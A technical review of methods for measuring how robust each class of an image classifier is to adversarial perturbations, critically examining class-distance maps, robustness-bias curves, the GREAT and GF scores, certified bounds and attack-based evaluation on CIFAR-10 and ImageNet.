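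In an invented example, automobile and cat are 4 apart, automobile and dog 5, and cat and dog 2. With all three links in place and probabilities inversely proportional to distance, the totals are 1.27 for cat, 1.11 for dog and 0.62 for automobile. Cat ranks first because it is fairly close to both other classes. But the average distance is about 3.7, and using that as the forbidden distance would remove both links to automobile. According to the map, no attack could then turn an automobile into another class, which is hard to believe, especially since Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks could reach every target class from every true class.

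### How well the map predicted the target classes

Pan and colleagues tested four networks. Two had one hidden layer, one for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST, 98% clean accuracy) and one for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST, 89%). The other two were CIFAR-10 classifiers, a ResNet-32 (82% accuracy) and a simplified version of an older design (72%). They call the last one "ImageNet", although it was trained on CIFAR-10.

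One of their two tests was entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, calculated as −Σ p log p over the probabilities p. If an attacked image is equally likely to end up in any of nine wrong classes, the entropy is 2.20 (with natural logarithms). Using the class distances to assign unequal probabilities lowered the entropy, and hopping distance lowered it most on all four networks. As the budget grew, the entropy rose and levelled off for digits and clothing, but rose and then fell for both CIFAR-10 networks.

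Lower entropy is weak evidence for the method. An even spread of probabilities over the nine classes has the highest possible entropy, so any uneven spread has lower entropy, even one chosen at random. For example, a forecast that the classifier will label every attacked cat a ship has zero entropy but is almost certainly wrong.

The other test is more useful because it checks the forecasts against the results of the attack. It measures how often attacked images ended up in one of the four classes that the method had named:

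| Network | In the four named classes |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 55.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, "ImageNet" | 94.4% |

If the images were spread evenly over the ten classes, any four classes would contain 40% of them. The CIFAR-10 results are far above that, but it's hard to say how surprising they are. If a strong attack pushes nearly every image into one or two classes, naming four classes has a good chance of including those by luck. The fall in entropy at large budgets would be consistent with this. Pan and colleagues instead attribute the fall to images whose label changed under a small perturbation and changed back under a larger one. In their example, the network labelled a frog as a deer at a budget of 0.1 and as a frog again at 0.2.

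The frog also shows a weakness of the attack. An attacker who may change pixels by up to 0.2 can also change them by only 0.1, so a larger budget should never make an image safer. But FGSM always uses the whole budget in one step and can overshoot. The paper used no other attack, and it tested budgets of up to 2.0. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 is enough to replace an image with any other. Pan and colleagues justify using a single attack on the grounds that images altered to fool one model often fool another. That compares different models under the same attack, so it doesn't tell us whether a different attack would send images to the same classes.

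Two of the supporting proofs also have problems. According to one lemma, an attack can move images of a class only into its neighbours on the adversarial map. But the map contains every link within the forbidden distance, which is defined as the limit of what an attack can do, so the lemma is true by definition and isn't evidence about real attacks. In the accompanying experiment, the average hopping distance travelled by attacked images stayed below the forbidden distance, but this doesn't show that every image stayed below it. Since the forbidden distance is itself based on an average, a fairer reading is that attacked images tended to end up in classes that were closer than average, which still gives the hypothesis some support.

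According to another lemma, entropy falls when errors go to a closer class. Its proof assumes that −p log p always falls as p grows, but −p log p rises until p reaches about 0.37. With nine wrong classes, most of the probabilities will be below that. The conclusion often holds anyway, because raising one probability lowers the others, but not always. For example, if 90% of errors go to a distant class and 10% to a near one, changing the split to 60% and 40% raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.67.

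### Later evidence for class distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, provide better support for the idea that nearby classes weaken each other. In adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, they measured the average distance from the centre of each CIFAR-10 class to the centres of the other nine, using the network's internal representation. Classes with a smaller average distance tended to have lower robust accuracy under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. The spread of images within a class, which earlier theories had emphasised, had no such relationship with robust accuracy.

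They also trained networks on the same cat images alongside different sets of four other classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when the others were animals, and the highest when the others were planes, ships, trucks and cars. A class's weakness therefore depends partly on which other classes the network has to tell it apart from. The distances are also useful in training. When Lee and colleagues used the similarity between classes in the representation to adjust how strongly the network trained on each class, robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 21.3% to 29.6%, while the average over all classes fell by less than a point.

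This evidence is about weak source classes, while Pan and colleagues were predicting targets. It also doesn't separate vulnerability to attack from ordinary error. In a test with pairs of classes, clean and robust accuracy for birds both improved as the other class became more distant. The paper's theory represents two classes as clouds of points. The formula for error is the same with and without an attack, except that an attack with budget ε in effect moves each cloud's centre towards the other by ε in every pixel value. Classes that are close together are therefore hard to tell apart with or without an attacker.

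### Robustness bias

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) uses the distance from each image to the decision boundary to compare groups instead of pairs of classes. A group can be a class or a set of images that share an attribute. A classifier has "robustness bias" if the images in one group are significantly closer to the boundary than the rest, or significantly farther away. In the paper's toy example, a classifier labels every image correctly, but an attacker with a certain budget could change its predictions for 70% of the images in one group and 30% in another. Counting ordinary errors would not reveal this difference.

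To measure this, they draw a curve for each group P. At each distance τ, its height is the share of the group's images that the classifier labels correctly and that are more than τ from the boundary:

I(τ) = (number of images in P that are correct and have boundary distance > τ) / (number of images in P)

If the distances are exact L2 distances, this is the group's robust accuracy at an L2 budget of τ. At τ = 0 it is the clean accuracy. Nanda and colleagues reduce the curve to one number by taking the area under it, subtracting the area for the other groups, and dividing the result by that second area. A score of −0.2 means the group's area is 20% smaller than that of the other groups, and a positive score means the group is safer.

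Because the curve starts at clean accuracy, the score mixes errors with distance. The area under the curve has a simple form:

**area = clean accuracy × mean boundary distance of the correct images**

A class with 90% accuracy and a mean distance of 0.4 has the same area, 0.36, as a class with 60% accuracy and a mean distance of 0.6. They therefore get the same robustness score, although the correctly classified images in the first class are much easier to attack. Dividing each curve by its starting height removes the effect of accuracy. The result is 1 minus the attack success rate at each budget, which matches the paper's formal definition of robustness bias because that definition considers only correctly classified images. Recent theory supports keeping accuracy and distance separate. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that a classifier's avoidable error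 under attack is comparable to the sum of its ordinary avoidable error and a term for how much of the data lies near the boundary, and that reducing the second term can increase the first.

Another drawback of the area is that it brings back the average distance. Nanda and colleagues say that counting the images beyond a given distance suits attacks better than comparing groups by average distance, as earlier work did. That is a good argument for using the curve itself. Suppose every image in one group is 0.5 from the boundary, while in another group half are at 0.1 and half at 1.1. The second group has the larger area (0.6 against 0.5, if all the images are correct), but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can flip half of it and none of the first group. A tester with a particular budget in mind should read the height of the curve at that budget.

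### Upper and lower estimates

Nanda and colleagues calculated the distances exactly for multinomial logistic regression, a simple linear model. For deep networks, they got a lower estimate from randomized smoothing and upper estimates from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change that produces an error.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on all of them, and combines the answers. This creates a new, smoothed classifier. If a large majority of the noisy copies get the same label, then a small change to the original image cannot overturn the result, because the noisy copies of the changed image would be mostly the same pictures. In the simplest version, if a share p of the copies get the winning label and the noise has standard deviation s, the label is safe within an L2 distance of s × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts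 a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With s = 0.25, a share of 99% gives a radius of 0.58 and a share of 60% gives 0.06. The guarantee holds with high probability, since it relies on a sample of copies, and it applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network may have a boundary much closer to the image. (Certified scores for whole classes build on guarantees of this kind.)

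The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with its 100 classes and with 20 broader ones) and two collections of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace, in which the networks predicted a person's age group. In the linear model, the median distance to the boundary was 0.40 for CIFAR-10, 0.10 for CIFAR-100, 0.06 for the broader CIFAR-100 classes, 0.38 for Adience and 0.12 for UTKFace. These numbers are risky to compare because Nanda and colleagues rescaled pixel values differently across collections. Within each collection, some classes were clearly closer to the boundary or farther from it than the rest, most noticeably in UTKFace and both versions of CIFAR-100.

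The deep networks showed similar gaps. In UTKFace, faces of people aged 40–60 and faces labelled "Black" were less robust than the rest in every network, while faces of people aged 0–15 and faces labelled "Asian" were more robust. Results for ages 15–25 and over 60 varied between networks. Adience showed hardly any gender bias. The networks' clean accuracy was only 66–71% on UTKFace and 46–51% on Adience, so the curves for both datasets start far below 100%, and group differences in ordinary error could explain a good part of the scores.

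To check the estimates, Nanda and colleagues counted how often two methods gave a group's score the same sign, meaning that they agreed on whether the group was more or less robust than the rest:

| Methods compared | Group scores compared | Same sign |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool and exact distance | 151 | 125 (83%) |
| Carlini-Wagner and exact distance | 151 | 125 (83%) |
| Smoothing and exact distance | 151 | 101 (67%) |
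| DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, five deep networks | 755 | 708 (94%) |

The 83% figure for DeepFool is odd. On a linear model, DeepFool's first step is the exact formula, so the signs should always match. If the attacks ran on the linear model, the 26 mismatches must come from implementation details. If they ran on deep networks, the figure measures how often a deep network and a linear model have the same weak groups. The 94% agreement between the two attacks is reassuring, although both give upper estimates of the distance and could miss the same nearby boundaries.

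Smoothing and the attacks gave the same sign for about 73–83% of the scores on Adience, UTKFace and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and many classes may be close enough to the average for a small error to change the sign. Nanda and colleagues warn against reading too much into this comparison, since smoothing changes the classifier before measuring it. The disagreement still matters when searching for weak classes, because the list would depend on which estimate the tester chose. Agreement on signs is also an easy test, since two methods could agree on every sign and still rank different classes lowest.

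Nanda and colleagues also added a penalty to training to reduce robustness bias, using the linear formula as a quick estimate of distance. This narrowed the gaps, for example between "cat" and the other CIFAR-10 classes. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a finding by Tran and colleagues that other attempts to make a classifier fairer can reduce the average distance to the boundary, which makes images easier to attack.

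### An attackability score for concept-based models

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) defines an attackability score for concept bottleneck models, which work in two stages. A network first estimates how strongly an image shows each of a list of concepts that people can understand, such as "has a curved beak". A second stage, usually linear, then chooses the label from those concepts alone. When the second stage is linear, the formula for boundary distance applies to it, with concepts in place of pixels. The attackability score is 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest change to the concept values that alters the label. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. An image at a distance of 0.5 scores 2, and one at 0.1 scores 10.

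Averaging over the images of a class gives the class a score as a source, and a variant measures the distance to one chosen target class. The average behaves differently from the area used by Nanda and colleagues. For example, a class with two images at a distance of 1 and a class with images at 0.1 and 1.9 have the same mean distance, but their attackability scores are 1 and about 5.3. The score therefore highlights classes with a few very exposed images, but a single image almost on the boundary can dominate the result.

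Sridhar defines the class scores but reports only averages over the whole dataset, so there is no evidence yet on whether they find weak classes. The experiments used 15 of the 200 species in a collection of bird photographs, with 312 concepts. An ordinary model had 72.2% accuracy, an average distance of 0.46 and an attackability of 2.196. Sridhar then added a training term that rewards larger distances. Sridhar claims in the abstract that this raised the distance to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. In the results table, however, the model with a distance of about 4,250 had only 61.6% accuracy. Sridhar's recommended setting had 70.2% accuracy and a distance of 14.3.

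The largest distances cannot be right. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A straight line between two images with different labels must cross a boundary, so no image can be more than 17.7 from a boundary. The boundary distances of two such images also can't add up to more than 17.7, which limits the average to about 8.8 unless one label covers most of the images. Even the recommended model's 14.3 is above that limit.

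If concept values can change by at most L per unit of pixel change, an attacker who needs to move them a distance ρ has to change the pixels by at least ρ/L. A model can therefore have a large ρ and still be easy to attack if small pixel changes have a large effect on its concepts. To compare how easily two classes can be attacked, a tester would need to know how sensitive the concepts are to pixel changes for images of each class.

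## Guaranteed bounds computed class by class

A robustness estimate based on an attack is too high if the attack is too weak. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in *RobustBench* with 50 CIFAR-10 images and a classifier known for its robustness. The classifier has 58% robust accuracy under a basic projected gradient descent attack, but 52% under a version of AutoAttack that has the same perturbation budget and needs less compute than the full one. So at least three images withstood the basic attack only because it was too weak.

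A proven lower bound on an image's distance to the decision boundary holds for every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. If the bound is 0.4 in L2 distance, no smaller change can alter the image's label. A low bound doesn't prove weakness, so a tester can use bounds only to show that a class is robust.

Averaging the bounds over a class loses some of the guarantee, because the average doesn't protect any particular image.

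### The GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed a bound that takes one forward pass per image. It uses a generative model, which is a network trained to produce new pictures that resemble an existing collection. The steps are:

1. Choose a class and generate a picture of it.
2. Run the classifier and convert each class score to a number f between 0 and 1.
3. Subtract the highest number for any wrong class from the number for the true class. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
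4. Multiply by √(π/2), which is about 1.253. This is the local score.
5. Repeat for many pictures and average the local scores.

**local score = √(π/2) × max(f(true class) − highest f of any other class, 0)**

If a classifier gives a picture of a cat scores of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "automobile", the two highest softmax confidences differ by 0.46, so the picture's local score is 0.57. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker would need an L2 change of at least 0.57 to alter the label.

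They use generated pictures because they want a result for the whole population of possible images, which a fixed test set may represent badly. With generated faces, an outside auditor can also test a face-recognition service without handling anyone's photograph. For CIFAR-10, they used 500 pictures from the StyleGAN2 generator. On one large classifier, computing the score took 0.038 seconds per picture, compared with 61 seconds for AutoAttack.

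### What the theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues state a theorem that the mean local score over all the pictures a generator can produce is no greater than their mean boundary distance, with pictures the classifier already mislabels assigned a distance of zero. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that each local score is a certified radius for its picture.

If the gap between two class outputs changes by at most L for each unit of L2 change in the image, the label cannot change within a distance of gap / L. This extends the formula for linear classifiers, where L is the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. L is hard to find in a deep network, so Li and colleagues replace it with √(2/π), about 0.80, for every classifier, which makes the distance 1.253 times the gap.

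This constant comes from a lemma about functions averaged over Gaussian noise. In the proof, the noise is the random input to the generator, but the attacker changes the pixels of the finished picture. The lemma limits how fast the average can change when the generator's input shifts, which doesn't limit how fast the classifier's outputs change with the pixels. The proof has another gap because its inequality describes one change added to every picture at once, while a real attacker can choose a different change for each picture.

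Rescaling shows that something must be missing. Multiplying the cat picture's class scores by ten raises its local score with softmax from 0.57 to 1.25, although no boundary has moved. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues replace softmax with the sigmoid function, which converts each class score separately to a number between 0 and 1. With sigmoid, the picture's local score is 0.09, and multiplying its class scores by ten lowers this almost to 0. The theorem allows both functions, so the same picture could have a "certified" distance of almost 0, 0.09, 0.57 or 1.25.

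A CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, listed on the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, provides a counterexample. It has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. Every test image is therefore either misclassified or within 0.5 of a boundary, so the mean boundary distance is at most 0.5. But lowering the softmax temperature pushes the local score of every correctly classified image towards 1.253, and the mean score towards 0.9478 × 1.253 = 1.19. Li and colleagues place no condition on the generator, so their theorem should also hold for one that outputs exactly these test images.

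The formula would give a real bound only if someone showed that the gap between the classifier's outputs changes by no more than 0.80 per unit of L2 change. Sharpening the softmax can break the bound because it makes the outputs change faster.

Li and colleagues compared their scores with the Carlini-Wagner attack. On 20 generated pictures, each local score was lower than the change the attack needed. The average scores for 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers were also lower than the average changes needed. These results are consistent with the scores being lower bounds, but the attack gives only an upper estimate of the true distance. All 17 classifiers also came from the RobustBench ranking of robust models. They left out models with zero robust accuracy, which are the most likely to have scores above their true distances.

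### Calibrating the score against an attack

Li and colleagues also tried to improve the ranking of models by searching for the temperature at which the 17 scores best matched the models' order under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The rank correlation with RobustBench's robust accuracies rose from 0.66 to 0.90.

The result depended heavily on the method used to convert class scores to numbers between 0 and 1. The correlation was −0.50 with softmax alone, even after tuning, 0.71 with sigmoid alone, and 0.90 with sigmoid followed by softmax. Calibration raised the score of one model, Gowal2020, from 0.124 to 1.116. This ninefold increase is hard to reconcile with the score being a certified distance, because calibration didn't change the labels or boundaries.

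One experiment in the paper compared groups of images within a single classifier. Li and colleagues generated 500 faces for each of four groups and submitted them to six online services that predict gender. For one service, DeepFace, they also ran a black-box attack with 100 queries per image and an L2 budget of 2:

| Group | GREAT Score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.979 | 84.4% |
| Young | 0.774 | 72.6% |
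| With eyeglasses | 0.763 | 65.8% |
| Without eyeglasses | 0.969 | 89.0% |

The score correctly picked out the weaker group in each pair, young faces and faces with eyeglasses. This evidence is encouraging but limited to two comparisons on one service. Ordinary mistakes lower both robust accuracy and the score, which counts each one as zero, so the two measures could agree because the service makes more ordinary mistakes on the weaker groups. Some of those mistakes may not be real, since the "true" genders came from another classifier.

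### Splitting the score by class

The GF-Score (short for GREAT-Fairness Score) averages the same local scores separately for each true class. Shah and colleagues call the result a "certified" robustness profile, but averaging by class does not make the local scores any better proven. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose if the classifier's confidences are unreliable. A loose lower bound is still valid because it is only too low, but this one can also be too high.

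They report that the class scores average back to the overall score with no numerical error in all 22 models they tested. This confirms the code is correct but isn't evidence about robustness, because any average splits up this way.

Misclassified images score zero, so each class score combines two things:

**class score = clean accuracy × mean local score of the correct images**

As with the area under the robustness curves of Nanda and colleagues, a low number could come from ordinary errors, small margins or both.

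Shah and colleagues summarise the class scores with four measures, some of which they borrowed from economics. For the CIFAR-10 classifier Rony2019, the ten scores are:

| Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.212 | 0.370 | 0.193 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.129 | 0.232 | 0.298 | 0.306 | 0.278 |

Their mean is 0.222. The four measures work out as follows:

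- **Worst-Case Class Robustness** is the lowest class score, here 0.096 for cats.
- **Robustness Disparity Index** is the highest score minus the lowest: 0.370 − 0.096 = 0.274.
- **Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient** adapts a standard measure of income inequality. It is the average difference between two classes, over all 100 ordered pairs (including each class with itself), divided by twice the mean: 0.0996 / 0.444 = 0.224. A value of zero means that all classes have the same score.
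- **Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score** is the mean minus a penalty for disparity. With the paper's penalty weight of 0.5, it is 0.222 − 0.5 × 0.274 = 0.085.

The worst-case score is the most useful for finding weak classes, provided that the tester also records which class it belongs to. The other scores measure how unevenly a model performs across classes but don't identify the weak ones.

The disparity index and the Gini coefficient can also give opposite answers about which model is fairer. Shah and colleagues conclude from the disparity index that more robust models tend to be less fair. On CIFAR-10, they call Wu2020 the fairest model, with an index of 0.111, and Augustin2020 the most unequal, with 0.435. But by the Gini coefficient, Augustin2020 is the more equal of the two, with 0.142 against Wu2020's 0.194. The five models with the highest overall scores also have the five lowest Gini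 coefficients.

The conflict arises because the disparity index grows with the overall level of the scores. Doubling every class score would double the index but leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. A model with a mean score of 0.1 has little room for a large gap between its classes, so the trade-off between robustness and fairness could come partly from the scale of the scores. Temperature also affects that scale, which makes it risky to compare disparity indices between models.

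### Ranking models and ranking classes

Shah and colleagues tested 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and five ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. "Cat" had the lowest class score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four, though in one of those four the two scores are equal to three decimal places. "Automobile" had the highest score in ten models. The cause of this pattern may lie in the images or in the networks.

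But the paper doesn't compare any class's score with the results of attacks on that class. Its main evidence is the rank correlation between models' overall scores and their robust accuracies, which Shah and colleagues report as 0.871 for the 17 CIFAR-10 models and 1.000 for the five ImageNet models. A score could rank models perfectly and still rank the classes within each model in the wrong order.

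They calibrated the scores for these correlations without using attack results, by choosing the temperature at which the scores of the different models best match their published clean accuracies. They justify this by saying that more robust models tend to have higher clean accuracy within the same family of defences. That may be true of some families, but elsewhere in the paper they describe a fundamental tension between robustness and clean accuracy. Outside a family, clean accuracy can be a very misleading guide to robustness, as shown by the RobustBench classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy.

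This calibration makes it hard to tell what the score adds, because the better it works, the more closely the ranking by score matches the ranking by clean accuracy, which was already available. On ImageNet, the chosen temperature was 0.10, which multiplies every class score by ten before softmax. Most correct images will then have local scores near 1.253, and a model's overall score will be roughly its clean accuracy times 1.253. The perfect correlation may be little more than a ranking by clean accuracy. With five models, a random order also has a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly, before accounting for the search over temperatures.

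An older copy of the RobustBench leaderboard gives clean accuracies for eight of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Score, uncalibrated | Score, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal2020, extra data | 80.53% | 94.74% | 0.480 | 0.344 |
| Gowal2020 | 74.50% | 90.90% | 0.111 | 0.207 |
| Wu2020 | 73.66% | 88.51% | 0.105 | 0.173 |
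| Augustin2020 | 72.91% | 91.08% | 0.488 | 0.304 |
| Engstrom2019 | 69.24% | 90.83% | 0.126 | 0.252 |
| Rice2020 | 67.68% | 88.67% | 0.117 | 0.212 |
| Rony2019 | 66.44% | 89.05% | 0.222 | 0.324 |
| Ding2020 | 66.09% | 88.02% | 0.086 | 0.235 |

On these eight models, clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.69 with robust accuracy, compared with 0.29 for the uncalibrated score and about zero for the calibrated score. Eight models are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that the attack-free score improves on clean accuracy. The version that Li and colleagues calibrated against an attack does better on the same models, at 0.83.

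The uncalibrated score can rank models differently from AutoAttack. Rony2019 scores 0.222, twice the "certified" robustness of Gowal2020 at 0.111, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is lower, at 66.4% compared with 74.5%. This may be because the two networks' class scores are on different scales, or because their outputs change at different rates as the pixels change, since the formula doesn't correct for either difference.

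The near-zero correlation for the calibrated score is surprising given the reported 0.871. The full set of 17 calibrated scores in the paper's appendix gives a correlation of only about 0.52, lower than the 0.66 without calibration. The uncalibrated scores reproduce their reported correlation. Either the appendix contains the wrong calibrated scores or the reported 0.871 is wrong, so it would be unwise to rely on that figure until Shah and colleagues resolve the discrepancy.

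### How many images each class needs

Even if the local score were a sound bound, a class average from a limited number of images would have some sampling error. Shah and colleagues limit this error with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of independent values in a fixed range. With K classes and n images in each, every class average is within the following distance of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ:

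**error ≤ √(π × ln(2K/δ) / (4n))**

For ten classes, 1,000 images per class and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.069. The difference between two classes can be wrong by up to twice as much, 0.137. The highest and lowest class scores are only 0.111 apart in Wu2020, 0.121 in Gowal2020 and 0.127 in Ding2020, so the bound is too loose to show that any classes within these models differ. It is also too loose to identify the weakest class in any of the 17 models, because the lowest and second-lowest scores are never more than 0.118 apart.

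Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, though, because it allows for the widest possible spread of local scores within a class. An average close to zero rules out such a spread, since scores cannot be negative. For Wu2020, the averages are 0.047 for dogs and 0.158 for horses. With 1,000 images each, the standard error of the difference can't be more than about 0.015, so the gap of 0.111 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.015 between dogs and cats in the same model could easily be due to chance. Shah and colleagues don't report standard errors for each class, which would help determine whether more of these gaps are real.

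ImageNet is harder because it has only 50 test images for each of its 1,000 classes. With so few images, the formula gives an error of about 0.41 for each class (a figure caption in the paper gives about 0.35) and 0.82 for the difference between two classes. The five models have spreads of 1.13 to 1.23, so their classes differ, but a list of the ten or twenty weakest classes would be unreliable.

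Two of the ImageNet models have a worst-class score of 0.000. To average below 0.0005 over 50 images, a classifier must get nearly all of them wrong or be right by tiny margins. Shah and colleagues take the score to mean that the class has no certified robustness, but a table of clean accuracies by class would probably have revealed the same problem.

Using more images reduces only the sampling error. It doesn't supply the missing limit on how fast the outputs change or correct a generator that produces unrealistic cats. It is also unclear which images the GF-Score used. Shah and colleagues say they followed the procedure with generated images, but their numbers nearly match Li and colleagues' results on real test images. For Gowal2020 with extra data, for example, Shah and colleagues report 0.480, while Li and colleagues report 0.481 on real images and 0.534 on generated ones.

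### Class scores from sounder certificates

Randomized smoothing avoids the flaw in the GREAT Score's proof because it adds noise to the pixels an attacker would change. A tester can group the certified images by class and count how many are safe at a given L2 distance. Apart from sampling error, this gives a lower bound on each class's robust accuracy at that distance. To benefit, a developer has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which needs many forward passes per image. Shah and colleagues note that no one had combined such certificates with measures of disparity between classes.

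*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives a statistical bound on the worst-class error of a smoothed classifier. An important quantity in the bound is the largest eigenvalue of the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix, which is calculated from the whole matrix. The guarantee therefore takes into account how classes are confused with one another, whereas the GF-Score treats each class separately.

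Certificates can also distinguish between kinds of mistake. *Provably Robust Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2023) adapts randomized smoothing to a table that marks each pair of true class and wrong label as harmful or harmless, so the certified distance has to rule out only the harmful mistakes. If mistaking a cat for a dog is harmless but mistaking it for an automobile is harmful, a cat picture close to the "dog" boundary may still have a large certified distance. Marking only the mistakes that end in one label as harmful would give a bound for that label as a target class, which neither the GREAT Score nor the GF-Score provides.

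## Measuring each class by attacking it

Attacking the images of each class measures the class's vulnerability directly, whereas confidence, distance and computed bounds are indirect evidence. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered image.

Nobody can calculate exact robust accuracy for a network of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (widely believed to have no efficient solution) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy from below with guaranteed bounds and from above with attacks. According to Croce and colleagues, the estimate from attacks is typically much closer to the true value. Occasionally the two are nearly equal. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) used attacks to measure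 93.96% robust accuracy for a digit classifier trained in a way that made it easy to certify, and its certificates guarantee at least 93.32%.

Attacks can prove that a class is weak, but not that it is weaker than another class. If a classifier still labels 25% of cat pictures correctly under attack, its robust accuracy on those pictures is at most 25%. If it labels 37% of deer pictures correctly, a better attack might still bring that figure below the one for cats.

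### Running the test

The tester first chooses how to measure the size of a change and how large it can be. RobustBench uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. The tester then runs a strong set of attacks, usually AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it from four methods, each of which attacks only the images that survived the previous ones:

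1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.** This is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
2. **Targeted Auto-PGD.** This aims at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. **Targeted FAB.** This also uses nine target classes, but looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
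4. **Square Attack.** This black-box method makes up to 5,000 queries and searches at random for changes that help.

Targeted Auto-PGD doesn't use cross-entropy because cross-entropy can fail when a classifier is extremely confident. The confidence in the true class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient (how fast the error changes with each pixel) to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein replaced it with an objective based on this ratio:

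**(true class score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)**

The attack tries to make the ratio negative. For a cat picture with scores of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "automobile", the ratio is 1/4. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it at 1/4, so inflated confidence no longer hides the right direction. (The targeted version uses the score of the target class in place of the highest other score, with a slightly different denominator.)

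Finally, the tester groups the results by true class and lists each class's clean accuracy, robust accuracy, attack success rate and row of the confusion matrix. The wrong labels in that matrix depend partly on how AutoAttack works, because it stops attacking an image after the first success and two of its methods aim at chosen classes. To find weak target classes, it is better to run a separate untargeted attack or to aim at every target class in turn.

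### The studies that established uneven robustness

Benz, Zhang and colleagues published both their results and the plan they made before running the experiments in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. Their ordinary ResNet-56 had a clean accuracy of 92.9% on CIFAR-10, with its worst class about 9 points lower. With adversarial training, clean accuracy fell to 78.9%, and the worst class was about 30 points below that average. When the adversarially trained network was attacked, its average accuracy was 48.8%. Its worst class, cat, was more than 30 points lower, so it classified fewer than 19% of cat pictures correctly.

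These figures roughly separate ordinary errors from vulnerability to attack. If cat was also the worst class before the attack, it was weak in both ways, with a clean accuracy of about 49% and an attack success rate above 60%, compared with 38% overall.

Benz and colleagues also tested whether different network designs have the same weak classes by comparing, for each pair of designs, how far each class was above or below the average. The similarity, which here is close to an ordinary correlation, was above 0.93 for every pair on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet, but only 0.64 for the two designs they tried on MNIST digits. These comparisons used unaltered images, so they show that the same classes tend to be difficult for different networks, but not that the same classes are easy to attack.

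Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) compared classes under attack in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of adversarial training and attacked each network in five ways, with a stated L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy for the network with the most basic kind of adversarial training. The last two attacks are black-box, one using a substitute network and the other using queries.

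| Class | FGSM | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner | Transfer | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 73.7% | 63.8% | 67.5% | 84.5% | 67.5% |
| Automobile | 81.2% | 71.6% | 79.5% | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| Bird | 51.9% | 39.1% | 43.0% | 71.0% | 43.7% |
| Cat | 41.5% | 25.3% | 37.7% | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Deer | 54.2% | 36.7% | 41.5% | 78.9% | 42.7% |
| Dog | 49.4% | 38.6% | 41.0% | 69.2% | 49.0% |
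| Frog | 73.9% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 86.3% | 53.7% |
| Horse | 72.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 82.9% | 60.1% |
| Ship | 78.5% | 63.1% | 71.5% | 87.6% | 64.4% |
| Truck | 78.5% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 86.4% | 71.1% |

Cat was the weakest class and automobile the strongest in all 20 combinations of training method and attack, but the gap between them depended on the attack. Switching from the single-step FGSM to projected gradient descent lowered cat by 16 points and automobile by 10. The gap varied more between the two black-box attacks, from 19 points under the transfer attack to 46 under the query attack. A company that tests its service only with transferred images could therefore conclude that its classes are much closer in robustness than they are.

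Tian and colleagues also found gaps in all six image datasets they tested, from 6 points between the best and worst digits in MNIST to 78 points between the best and worst classes in ImageNet. They say adversarial training makes these gaps much larger than standard training does. But they compared the clean accuracy of ordinary networks with the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones, so the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of the attack. The figures from Benz and colleagues are better evidence because both kinds of network were measured on clean images, and the worst class fell further below the average after adversarial training.

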